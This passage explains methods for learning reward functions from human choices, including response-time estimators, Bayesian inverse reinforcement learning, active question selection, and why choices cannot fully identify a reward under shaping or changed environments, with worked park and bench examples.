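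Their test used 200 simulated people, called "digital twins", which were language-model personas that other researchers had built from interviews of about 500 questions each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers calculated each persona's weights from these probabilities, so they knew the true average. With a large training set, the standard fit was 63 degrees from that average and the sign estimator was 41 degrees from it. The share of pairs in which the fitted ranking disagreed with the true average fell from 11.6% with the standard fit to 8.2% with the sign estimator. The paper's text describes this as a reduction of about 40%, but the figures in its table give 29%.

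The method helped even though the personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, which is encouraging. It also beat a more complicated procedure that used the personas' identities to sort them into groups. But an error of 41 degrees is still large, and no humans took part in this comparison of the two estimators. The personas are a language model's guesses about people, and they disagreed with each other by only about 10 percentage points on a typical question.

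The symmetry assumption also excludes the case with the 70% majority, where most people are slightly above the average and a few are far below it. The pooled answers in that case favour X by 53% to 47%, so the sign estimator also ranks X first. It corrects the bias when people's preferences vary symmetrically around the average, but not when a minority has unusually strong preferences.

### Timing the answers

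Echenique and colleagues also record how long each person takes to answer. People usually decide faster when they care more about the difference between the options. Psychologists usually describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up as a random walk. The walk drifts towards the preferred option at a speed v, equal to the difference in utility, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary at distance b on either side of its starting point.

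If the observer ignores response times, this model gives the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 2b. The boundary b measures how much evidence people want before they commit, so it acts as the rationality coefficient.

Answering times provide information that the choices lack, because people with stronger preferences answer faster on average. With b = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1, the average time to answer is 0.23 units for a person who prefers X by 1 and 0.15 units for one who prefers Y by 3. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight w(t) for each answering time t, with larger weights for the fastest answers. If z is +1 when a person picks X and −1 when they pick Y, the average of z × w(t) for any one person equals that person's v. The average over any mixture of people, balanced or not, therefore equals their average v. In the example, it would converge to −0.2, which ranks Y above X. Each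 rater needs to answer only once, and the researcher doesn't need to know who they are.

The weights depend on b, which the researcher also has to estimate. This is done from the very fastest answers, because how often people answer almost instantly depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. The estimate converges slowly because such answers are rare.

In simulations, the error kept falling as data accumulated, while the error of the standard fit levelled off. Echenique and colleagues also used 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller amount of money today and 10 dollars after a delay of one day to one year. They estimated each person's preferences separately, treated the average as the truth, and tried to recover it from anonymous samples. With 5,000 answers, the cosine similarity to this target (1 means the same direction) was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993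 to 0.994 without, which correspond to angles of under 4 degrees and between 6 and 7 degrees.

That is a real improvement, but the standard fit had already nearly solved the problem, which involved preferences over only two features, money and delay. The target also came from Bradley-Terry fits to each person's choices, so it inherits their assumption about scale, and a person who answers more consistently counts as caring more.

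Rating chatbot responses would be a harder test. Raters would spend most of their time reading, and reading time has nothing to do with the strength of the preference. Standard data sets also don't record response times. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for time spent before the decision begins, and argue that response times would cost almost nothing to collect.

The more serious assumption is that everyone shares the same boundary. This is like assuming a common β, although here the data could in principle test the assumption. Suppose the 30% who favour Y prefer it by only 1 unit but are very careful, with b = 1.5. They pick Y exactly as often as people who prefer it by 3 units with b = 0.5, but they take 1.36 units of time on average instead of 0.15. With many timed answers from each rater, a researcher could distinguish careful raters from those with strong preferences. With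 one anonymous answer each, the researcher has to assume a common boundary, and would mistake a rater who clicks quickly to get through the task for one with strong preferences.

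## The posterior: representing uncertainty about what the person wants

Most of the methods so far produce a single reward function, the one that fits the data best. This works badly when data are scarce. After one walk along B, for example, the best-fitting w is infinite, because the more a walker dislikes flowers, the more likely they are to avoid route A. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each one a probability. Ramachandran and Amir treat the observed choices as evidence in Bayes' theorem:

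P(R | data) = P(data | R) × P(R) / P(data).

P(R) is the prior, and P(data | R) is the likelihood, which comes from the softmax rule. P(data) is the same for every reward function and only makes the posterior probabilities add to one.

In the park, an observer who starts with even odds on w = 0 and w = 2 reaches these probabilities for w = 2 after one walk:

| β | Walk along A | Walk along B | Walk along C |
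|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 11% | 87% | 87% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% | 98% |

B and C give the same figures because, as before, walking either route is evidence about w only because it shows that the walker rejected A. In the formula, exp(β R) for the chosen route cancels, so the two candidates differ only in their normalisers.

Ramachandran and Amir's printed formula for the posterior leaves out this evidence. It multiplies the prior by exp(β × the sum of Q\* over the observed actions) and treats everything else as a constant, although the normaliser of each choice depends on the reward. With that formula, the odds in the park example would stay at 1:1 after a walk along B or C. Jeon and colleagues' version keeps the normaliser.

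An observer who is unsure of β can give it a prior as well. If β is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2, the probability that w = 2 is 86% after a walk along B but only 76% after a walk along C. C is a poor route whatever w is, so taking it suggests that the walker is careless, and a careless walker's choices are weaker evidence about w.

### Where the prior matters

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between two limits when the observer has no other information. For problems where most states matter little, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior, which concentrates probability near zero. For planning tasks, they propose a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high ones.

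They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case. If the expert's policy is optimal and completely known, the algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. This prior turns the algorithm's preference for small rewards, which had looked like an arbitrary tie-breaker, into an explicit assumption that someone can dispute.

The prior has the most influence when the data provide little information. Suppose the prior on w is uniform from 0 to 4. After one walk along B at β = 1, the posterior mean of w is 2.4. If the upper limit is 10 instead, the mean is 5.5. A walker with w = 4 avoids A almost as reliably as one with w = 10, so one walk along B provides little evidence for either value over the other. The difference between the two means comes almost entirely from the upper limit the observer chose.

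### Sampling rewards, and why each step is expensive

With one unknown number, an observer can calculate the posterior directly. With a separate reward for each of 100 states and ten possible values for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ reward functions to consider. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible reward functions that spends time at each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, has five steps:

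1. Pick a random reward function from a grid and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Work out the value of every action under the proposed reward, assuming that the person keeps to the current policy afterwards. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, update the policy.
4. Divide the posterior probability of the proposed reward by that of the current one. Move to the proposed reward if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio.
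5. Return to step 2, recording each reward visited.

Because P(data) cancels in the ratio, the algorithm doesn't need to compute it. In the park example with β = 1, after the person walks along B, the algorithm always accepts a move from w = 0 to w = 2 but accepts the reverse move only 15% of the time. In the long run it spends 87% of its time at w = 2, matching the posterior probability of that value.

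Each step takes a lot of computation because the likelihood contains Q\*, and finding Q\* means solving the whole decision problem for the proposed reward. PolicyWalk reduces this work by starting from the previous policy, because a small change in reward usually changes the optimal policy very little. It still has to evaluate every action in every state at each step, and it needs many steps.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior and for a given accuracy, the number of steps grows no faster than N², where N is the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They say this is no real restriction because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards, but choices depend only on the product of β and R, so shrinking the rewards without raising β means assuming a much noisier expert. If β rises to compensate, their bound grows exponentially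 with N.

In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the method's estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value. The simulated experts were a learner stopped before it had finished learning and a planner that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither followed the softmax rule, so the method has at least some tolerance for a wrong choice model.

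### One belief, several kinds of feedback

The posterior from one observation can serve as the prior for the next, even if the two are different kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues show that this requires, for each kind of feedback, a choice set and a mapping ψ from each option to a trajectory. The mapping is needed because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a shove or a button press.

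| Feedback | Choice set | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent by the push |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping where the robot is, or carrying on as planned |

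In a correction, someone pushes a robot arm while it is moving. The push changes the arm's position at only one moment, so Jeon and colleagues look for the trajectory closest to the original plan that passes through the new position and has the same start and end. Their measure of closeness spreads the change smoothly over the moments before and after the push. They then apply the softmax rule as if the person had chosen this trajectory over those that other pushes would have produced.

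Suppose a robot is about to carry the walker's bag along A, and the walker switches it off at the gate. Leaving the bag at the gate has a value of −7 (an invented figure) whatever w is. Carrying on has a value of −4 if w = 0 and −8 if w = 2. At β = 1, the walker would switch the robot off 5% of the time if w = 0 and 73% of the time if w = 2, so switching it off favours w = 2 by 15 to 1. Leaving the robot on would favour w = 0 by 3.5 to 1, provided the walker was paying attention.

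To combine observations c₁ to cₙ, Jeon and colleagues multiply their likelihoods:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | R) = Πᵢ exp(βᵢ R(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ R(ψᵢ(c))),

where each sum runs over every option c in that observation's choice set. Each kind of feedback has its own β, since people may be better at judging routes than at steering a robot. If the observer has also seen one walk along B, the combined odds are about 100 to 1 for w = 2. Multiplying assumes that the observations are independent once the reward is known. If the walker avoided A both times because it was muddy that day, the observer has counted one reason twice.

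The same method applies to written instructions, and even to the state in which people have left a room. But the choice sets for demonstrations, corrections and switching off are guesses, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

A demonstration gives information about many features at once, but it is often clumsy. A comparison is easier to get right but provides at most one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines the two in a method called DemPref. The robot forms a first posterior from one or more demonstrations, then refines it by asking the person to compare trajectories it generates.

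In simulations of driving, a lunar landing and a robot arm, one demonstration and 10 comparisons brought DemPref's posterior as close to the true reward as 30, 35 and 20 comparisons did, respectively, without a demonstration. The simulated users answered according to the softmax rule, and their demonstrations came from a planner that knew the true reward, so the results would probably be worse with real people.

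More demonstrations did not always help. Three worked better than one for the lunar landing and, early on, for driving, but worse for the robot arm. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and that several poor ones concentrate the belief on the wrong rewards, which the comparisons then have to correct.

Their formula may contribute to this. Like Ramachandran and Amir's, it leaves out the normaliser, so the first posterior favours any weights that give the demonstration a high score, even if those weights give higher scores to other trajectories the person could have shown.

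In one study, 15 people each trained a real Fetch robot arm with both Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, using five demonstrations, and DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. More people thought the robot did the task better with DemPref, and more would choose DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find DemPref easier to use, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison.

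The robots trained only on demonstrations did surprisingly badly. Many participants struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, and some of the learned rewards put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that the robot did not try to reach its goal when the obstacle was nearby.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) extends the method and offers a proof that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with questions. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing one. This argument is sound for a single question, but for a series it also requires that picking the best question at each step gives the best series, which is not guaranteed.

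Jeon and colleagues let an algorithm choose the kind of feedback in a set of grid worlds and found the same order, with demonstrations more useful at first and comparisons more useful later. Their experiment assumed that people never made mistakes.

### Choosing the next question

A robot that keeps a posterior can work out how much it expects to learn from a question before asking it. Bıyık and colleagues choose the question Q with the highest expected information gain:

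I(Q) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)].

H is entropy in bits, and the expectation E is over the current posterior for the reward parameters θ. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is how uncertain the answer would still be if the robot knew the person's reward. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

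The table shows four questions for the park, with even odds on w = 0 and w = 2 and with β = 1.

| Which route is better? | Robot's uncertainty | Unpredictability if w were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1.000 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| A or C | 0.825 | 0.565 | 0.260 |
| B or C | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0 |
| B or an exact copy of B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

Watching one walk provides 0.472 bits of information about w, and asking the person to compare A and B provides almost exactly as much. One comparison can match one walk here because w is the only unknown. Asking them to compare B and C provides no information, because B is better by 2 points whatever w is.

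The last row shows a flaw in an earlier method called volume removal, which Palan and colleagues used. It selects questions whose answers are all equally likely, so it accounts only for the robot's uncertainty. By that standard, comparing B with its copy is as good as comparing B with A. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is always among the best by this measure. They give the example of a car that has only narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would split the range in half, but the owner could not tell the two speeds apart.

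They compared the two methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on the real robot arm. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the resulting behaviour (p < 0.05).

The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. Someone first has to choose how many bits of information justify taking a minute of the person's time. The robot then stops when no available question is expected to provide enough information to justify the time it would take.

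### Acting before the uncertainty is gone

To act under this uncertainty, the robot can choose the policy with the highest expected return over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward, so the robot has to solve only one decision problem. This holds because the return of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so averaging the returns gives the same result as averaging the rewards first.

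If the observer has seen one walk along A and assumes β = 0.5, w = 2 still has a probability of 24%, and the mean of w is 0.48. At that mean, A is worth −4.97 and B is worth −6, so a robot choosing for the walker takes A.

Choosing A for its average return is risky, because A is worth −8 if w = 2. A more cautious robot could maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst part of the posterior, such as the worst 10%. Here w = 2 throughout the worst 10%, so the robot takes B. It switches to A only when the probability of w = 2 falls below 5%, which takes two more walks along A.

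Which route is more cautious depends on how caution is measured. B has the better worst-case return, −6 compared with −8 for A. But if the robot minimises the most it could lose by not taking the best route, A and B are tied, because each could be 2 points worse than the other.

### Approximating the posterior at scale

Researchers have found ways to avoid solving the decision problem again for every candidate. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a sampling method called ValueWalk, which wanders through possible values of Q\* instead of possible rewards. Getting from Q\* back to the reward takes only one step:

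R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ E[max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′ and the expectation is over the next state s′. For a walker 10 steps from a goal, for example, a step towards it has Q\* = −10 and leads to a state worth −9, so its reward is −1. Cheaper steps also make it practical to compute the slope of the posterior, and ValueWalk uses the slope to propose better moves. But it is still a sampling method, and sampling becomes slow when there are many unknowns.

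Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. As Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, the researcher picks a family of simple distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The search maximises

E[log P(data | R)] − KL(q ‖ prior),

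where q is the approximating distribution and the expectation is over rewards drawn from it. The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises straying from the prior. This is much faster than sampling, but the result can be no better than the chosen family. If the true posterior has two separate peaks, a single bell curve cannot represent it.

An ensemble is simpler. The researcher trains several reward networks on the same data, with different random starting points or different subsets, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues asked about the pairs of clips on which their networks disagreed most, although they found that this hurt performance in some tasks. Each network is a best fit to its data, so the networks can all agree even when the data are weak evidence. After one walk along B, fitting would raise w as high as it could go in every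 member of an ensemble. The ensemble would show almost no uncertainty, while an observer with the two original candidates and β = 1 would still give w = 0 a 13% chance.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest-scale results so far for a full posterior. Its method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to output a Gaussian distribution over Q\* and derives the reward from it with the equation above. QVIRL also models how the uncertainties in different Q-values are related. This matters because adding the same number to every action's value in a state does not affect the person's choices, so an observer may know the differences between the values well but know very little about their overall level.

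The method needs two approximations, because the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian and the average of a softmax over them has no exact formula. Bajgar and colleagues tested how much accuracy these approximations lose on 100 random grid worlds small enough for ValueWalk to sample the true posterior. Each world had 64 squares and five short demonstrations, which together covered at most 25 squares. They also tested AVRIL, an earlier variational method that keeps only a single estimate of Q\*. In the table, a return of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best possible policy.

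| Method | True reward within the 90% interval | Return when acting on the average | Return when acting cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 | 76 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 | 67 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 | 37 |

If a method represents uncertainty correctly, its 90% intervals should contain the truth about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals do, but AVRIL is far too confident, and acting on the average reward under its posterior was worse than acting at random.

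However, using QVIRL's posterior to choose a cautious policy achieved little. When returns were evaluated under ValueWalk's posterior, maximising CVaR raised QVIRL's average return in the worst 10% of cases from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered its overall average from 106 to 90. A cautious policy depends on the extremes of the posterior, which QVIRL seems to capture less well than the middle, as its authors acknowledge.

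QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, which no earlier Bayesian method for this problem had done. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 scored by IQ-Learn, a leading method that gives only a single estimate. QVIRL was much better than IQ-Learn at predicting the expert's moves in games it had not seen. Nobody can compute the true posterior for these games, so QVIRL's intervals were checked only on the grid worlds.

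### Confident and wrong

The experts in the grid worlds and the Atari games were programs that followed the softmax rule. The intervals in the grid worlds therefore show that QVIRL computes the posterior well when the choice model is right, but not how often its intervals would contain what a real person wants.

A posterior measures uncertainty only among the rewards on the list, and only if people choose as the model assumes. Suppose a walker takes C ten times in a row because it is shady, and the observer considers only w = 0 and w = 2. At β = 1, each walk favours w = 2 by 6.7 to 1, so after ten walks the odds are nearly 200 million to 1. The observer is practically certain that the walker dislikes trampling flowers, although the walker was only avoiding the sun. More walks along C would make the observer more certain.

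The observer could notice that something is wrong by checking whether the best candidate could plausibly have produced the data. Even if w = 2, the chance of ten walks in a row along C is about 1 in 5 billion. The posterior doesn't show this, because Bayes' theorem divides by P(data), which makes the probabilities add to one however badly every candidate fits.

Adding the right candidate would solve the problem in this case. Suppose the list had also included, with a prior probability of one in a million, a walker who doesn't mind flowers and values the shade on C at 6 points. After the ten walks, the observer would favour that candidate by more than 2,000 to 1. A reward that is not on the list has a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability stays at zero however many walks the observer sees.

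## What choices cannot reveal about the reward

If the true reward is on the observer's list and people choose exactly as the model assumes, more data will settle some questions. One walk along B barely separates w = 4 from w = 10, but a few thousand walks would be enough to tell them apart. At β = 1, a walker with w = 4 takes A about once in 460 walks, while a walker with w = 10 takes it about once in 75 million.

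The observer cannot answer other questions about the reward, no matter how much data they collect. For example, the walker might also gain 5 points for stepping into the shade of a tree and lose 5 points for stepping out. If every route begins and ends in the sun, these points cancel, so they change neither the return of any route nor any choice probability. The reward is then only partially identifiable, meaning that several reward functions predict exactly the same data.

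*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a data source as a function that turns a reward into data. If the function gives the same data for two rewards, no amount of that data can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless if all the indistinguishable rewards lead to the same result for the intended use, such as the same best policy. The analysis assumes that the observer knows the choice model, and the ambiguity is greater if the observer also has to learn how people err.

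### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, never changes which policy is best. It does change softmax probabilities unless β is divided by that number, so observers of a softmax chooser can determine the scale of the rewards only if they know β.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

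R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains. The return therefore falls by Φ(s₀), whatever the person does after the start. The shade bonus is an example with γ = 1. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is also shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that ends, the potential of the final state has to be zero, so adding a constant is not shaping. This is why a reward of +1 per step could make a walker avoid arriving.

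Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, an action that gives a reward of +3 or −3 with equal odds could instead give +1,000 or −1,000. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a result that never happens.

The proof that shaping leaves a softmax policy unchanged takes a few lines. Let Q and V solve the soft Bellman equations for R, and define Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Put the shaped reward and V′ into the equation for Q:

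Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = Q′(s, a).

The equation for V also holds, because subtracting the same number from every action's value in a state subtracts it from V. So Q′ and V′ solve the equations for the shaped reward, and because the solution is unique, they are its soft values. The policy depends only on Q − V, and Φ cancels in that difference. The same argument works for Q\*, with a maximum in place of the logarithm. Redistribution leaves the values unchanged because the reward enters these equations only through its average over the next states, which redistribution preserves.

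Suppose someone sits on one of two benches, one in the sun and one in the shade, and each minute either stays or moves to the other. The reward is 0 for sitting in the sun and 2 for sitting in the shade, minus 1 for moving. Let γ = 0.5 and β = 1, and shape this reward with Φ(sun) = 0 and Φ(shade) = 4. The last column gives the probabilities under softmax over Q\*.

| State and action | R | Q\* under R | R′ | Q\* under R′ | Probability under both |
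|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Sun, move | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| Shade, stay | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Shade, move | −1 | −0.5 | −5 | −4.5 | 1% |

Under R, this person enjoys the shade. Under R′, the person gets nothing from sitting in the shade but likes walking into it and hates walking out, and nobody could tell by watching which of the two rewards the person has.

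### Any value function will fit

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the same ambiguity from the other side. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose a number v(s) for each state in any way at all. Exactly one reward function of states and actions then makes that policy the maximum causal entropy policy and v its soft value function:

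R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

This is the soft Bellman equation solved for R. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each state. With the benches, there are four rewards but only two independent probabilities.

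One possible choice is v = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward the logarithm of the action's probability. If the percentages in the table came from a maximum causal entropy policy, this reward would be −0.97 for staying in the sun, −0.47 for moving to the shade, −0.01 for staying in the shade and −4.5 for leaving it. This reward fits the data as well as any other, even though it describes someone who gives no weight to the future and likes doing whatever they usually do.

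Cao and colleagues suggest that the 2008 maximum entropy method tacitly assumes such a short-sighted person. This is true when the transitions are random enough. It need not be true when they are deterministic, because the values of later states then cancel along a trajectory, so those values can be anything.

### What each data source leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out what each common data source leaves ambiguous about the reward, and Skalse and Abate prove the results for policies again in a more general framework. The table assumes unlimited data, a correct choice model and a known β where there is noise. An impossible step is one the environment never produces, and an unreachable step is one nobody can get to from a starting state.

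| Data source | What the observer still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that shows every best action | Anything except which actions are best in each state |
| Softmax over Q\* | Shaping and redistribution |
| Maximum causal entropy policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
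| Noiseless comparisons of segments of any length | Scaling and rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, everything except the order and signs of the rewards |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least scaling, shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | Exactly the three things in the row above |

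Optimal behaviour is consistent with by far the widest range of rewards. An observer can pick any new value for each state, set the rewards so that the best actions achieve those values, and let every other action fall short by any amount. In the bench example, a reward of 0 for moving to the shade or staying there and −1,000 for anything else would produce the same behaviour. If the person always breaks ties the same way, the observer can't recover the full set of best actions, because an equally good action that the person never takes looks like a bad one.

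The rows for policies assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state, but real demonstrations cover only the states people reach. A softmax chooser eventually tries everything within reach, so its demonstrations miss only the unreachable steps. An optimal demonstrator may never visit large parts of the environment, and rewards there are almost unconstrained, except that they can't be high enough to make the person leave the usual path.

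The results for segments are less useful in practice because they assume that segments of different lengths can be compared. This includes comparing a single step with no step, which shows whether the step is better than nothing. Christiano and colleagues' clips all had about the same length, so comparisons between them cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on segment length to future work.

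The table also implies that any ambiguity left by noisy comparisons of complete trajectories is also left by the trajectories that a softmax chooser produces. With unlimited data, these demonstrations would therefore add nothing to the comparisons, so the benefit that Palan and colleagues found from a first demonstration must come from learning faster. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity when each reveals something the other does not, but they find that most sources leave similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same.

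### Why mistakes are informative

Noisy comparisons leave less open than noiseless ones, although noise sounds like a nuisance. Someone who never errs reveals only the order of the options. If A is worth −4 and B is worth −6, this person always prefers A, and would do the same if B were worth −5. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the person prefers A 88% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. Turning the formula round gives the size of the difference:

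R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) log [P(A ≻ B) / P(B ≻ A)].

When an action's result is uncertain, the order alone may not determine the best policy, even in the environment where the person gave the answers. The earlier gamble with a prize of 9 or 11 points is an example.

All this extra information comes from the assumed shape of the noise. Suppose someone picks the worse option 12% of the time, no matter how much worse it is. An observer using the formula at β = 1 will conclude that every pair of options is about 2 points apart. In this case, the observer can detect the mistake by comparing choices across pairs. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 4, and the person should choose A over C 98% of the time, but they actually do so 88% of the time.

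Some errors in a choice model cannot be detected from the choices. Suppose three prizes are worth 0, 4 and 9 points to someone, but large amounts feel compressed when they choose, so their choices follow the softmax rule applied to the square roots of these values. An observer who assumes the softmax rule applies to the values themselves will fit the choices perfectly and conclude that the prizes are worth 0, 2 and 3. An even chance of 0 or 9 is worth 4.5 on average, so the person would do better with this gamble than with a certain 4. But the observer values the gamble at 1.5 and the certain prize at 2, and would therefore pick the certain prize. More comparisons between the prizes would make the observer more confident in the wrong values.

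Skalse and colleagues likewise warn that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. An observer should therefore be more confident in the inferred order of two options than in how much their rewards differ.

### Harmless at home

Most of this ambiguity does no harm if a system uses the learned reward in the same environment it learned it in. Shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. Redistribution doesn't change expected returns. Skalse and Abate conclude that data from a softmax or maximum causal entropy policy are enough to rank all policies from best to worst, provided the observer has the right choice model.

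Data from an optimal policy determine the best policy but almost never the order of the rest. If a walker always takes route B, the observer knows that B is best but not whether A or C comes second. This is a limitation for a robot that is too wide for route B and has to choose between A and C.

### A new environment

The outlook is much worse when something changes. A system may learn a reward in a simulator and use it in a real kitchen, or an economist may want to predict the effects of a new tax, as in the Danish car study. Each transformation is safe under some changes and unsafe under others:

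| Difference between the learned and true reward | New transition probabilities | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Same best policies | Same best policies |
| Potential shaping | Same best policies | Best policies can change |
| Redistribution | Best policies can change | Same best policies |

The earlier gamble pays +3 or −3 on a fair coin, and the alternative is a safe action worth 1. We can't tell from choices whether the gamble pays ±3 or ±1,000. If the coin instead lands on the winning side 51% of the time, the true gamble is worth 0.06, so the safe action is still better. Under the learned reward, the gamble might be worth 20, or −20 if winning and losing are reversed.

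Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the transition probabilities change, even slightly. For any affected state and action, and any value, at least one of the indistinguishable rewards gives that value as the expected reward in the new environment. Skalse and Abate find that some pairs of these rewards are as far apart as their distance measure allows.

The theorem covers every possible reward, but a small change in the odds can greatly change a gamble's value only if some rewards are enormous. If the observer knows that both results of the gamble are worth between −10 and 10 points, the 51% coin can shift the gamble's value by at most 0.2 points. The observer can't learn such a limit from the data, but assuming one will often be reasonable. The limit helps much less when the new environment produces results that never happened before, because choices give no evidence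 about those.

For example, if a fence goes up between the benches, someone in the sun who tries to move stays where they are. The true reward for trying is −1, so the person would give up. R′ gives 1 point for arriving in the shade, but a reward function that depends only on states and actions gives that point for the attempt, even if it fails. A system using it would push against the fence forever.

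Shaping can change the best policy when the discount factor changes. If we raise the potential of the shade from 4 to 1,000, the shaped reward is 499 for moving into the shade, −498 for each minute there and −1,001 for leaving. At γ = 0.5 the added terms cancel, and the behaviour is the same as in the table. At γ = 0.51 they no longer cancel. Moving to the shade and staying there is then worth −19 under the shaped reward, so the best plan is to stay in the sun, even though moving to the shade and staying is still worth about +1 under the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor can alter the best policy in this way, unless actions have no influence on the next state.

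This mistake is easy to make because the discount factor is often a technical setting. A team might infer a reward assuming that people discount at 0.95 and then train a robot on that reward at 0.99.

Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories would solve the problem with the coin. Because the person directly compares winning with losing, the reward remains ambiguous under redistribution only for unreachable steps. But this works only if people judge outcomes. If they judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, their answers depend only on the optimal advantage, which Skalse and colleagues show is unchanged by both shaping and redistribution. We would then learn no more about changed odds from comparisons than from demonstrations.

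### Watching the same person elsewhere

When a person's choices in one environment do not determine the reward, observing the person in another can help. Cao and colleagues prove that choices observed under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, are enough to recover a reward on states and actions up to a constant.

Their formula for R suggests why. It must give the same reward in both settings, so we can set the two versions equal. With subscripts for the two settings, and E for the average over next states, this gives

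(1/β) log [π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s)] = v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)] − v₁(s) + γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)]

for every state and action. There are nk equations, and the unknowns are the 2n values in v₁ and v₂. One freedom always remains, since adding the same constant to every reward changes neither policy. The settings are different enough if the equations leave no other freedom.

In the bench example, observing choices at any second discount factor is enough to distinguish R from R′. The two rewards predict the same behavior at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.9, under softmax over Q\*, someone in the sun moves to the shade 85% of the time with R and 52% with R′.

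Researchers can't directly set someone's discount factor, but they can get a similar effect by changing the chance that the task ends at each step. For example, if a park might close at any minute, future minutes there count for less.

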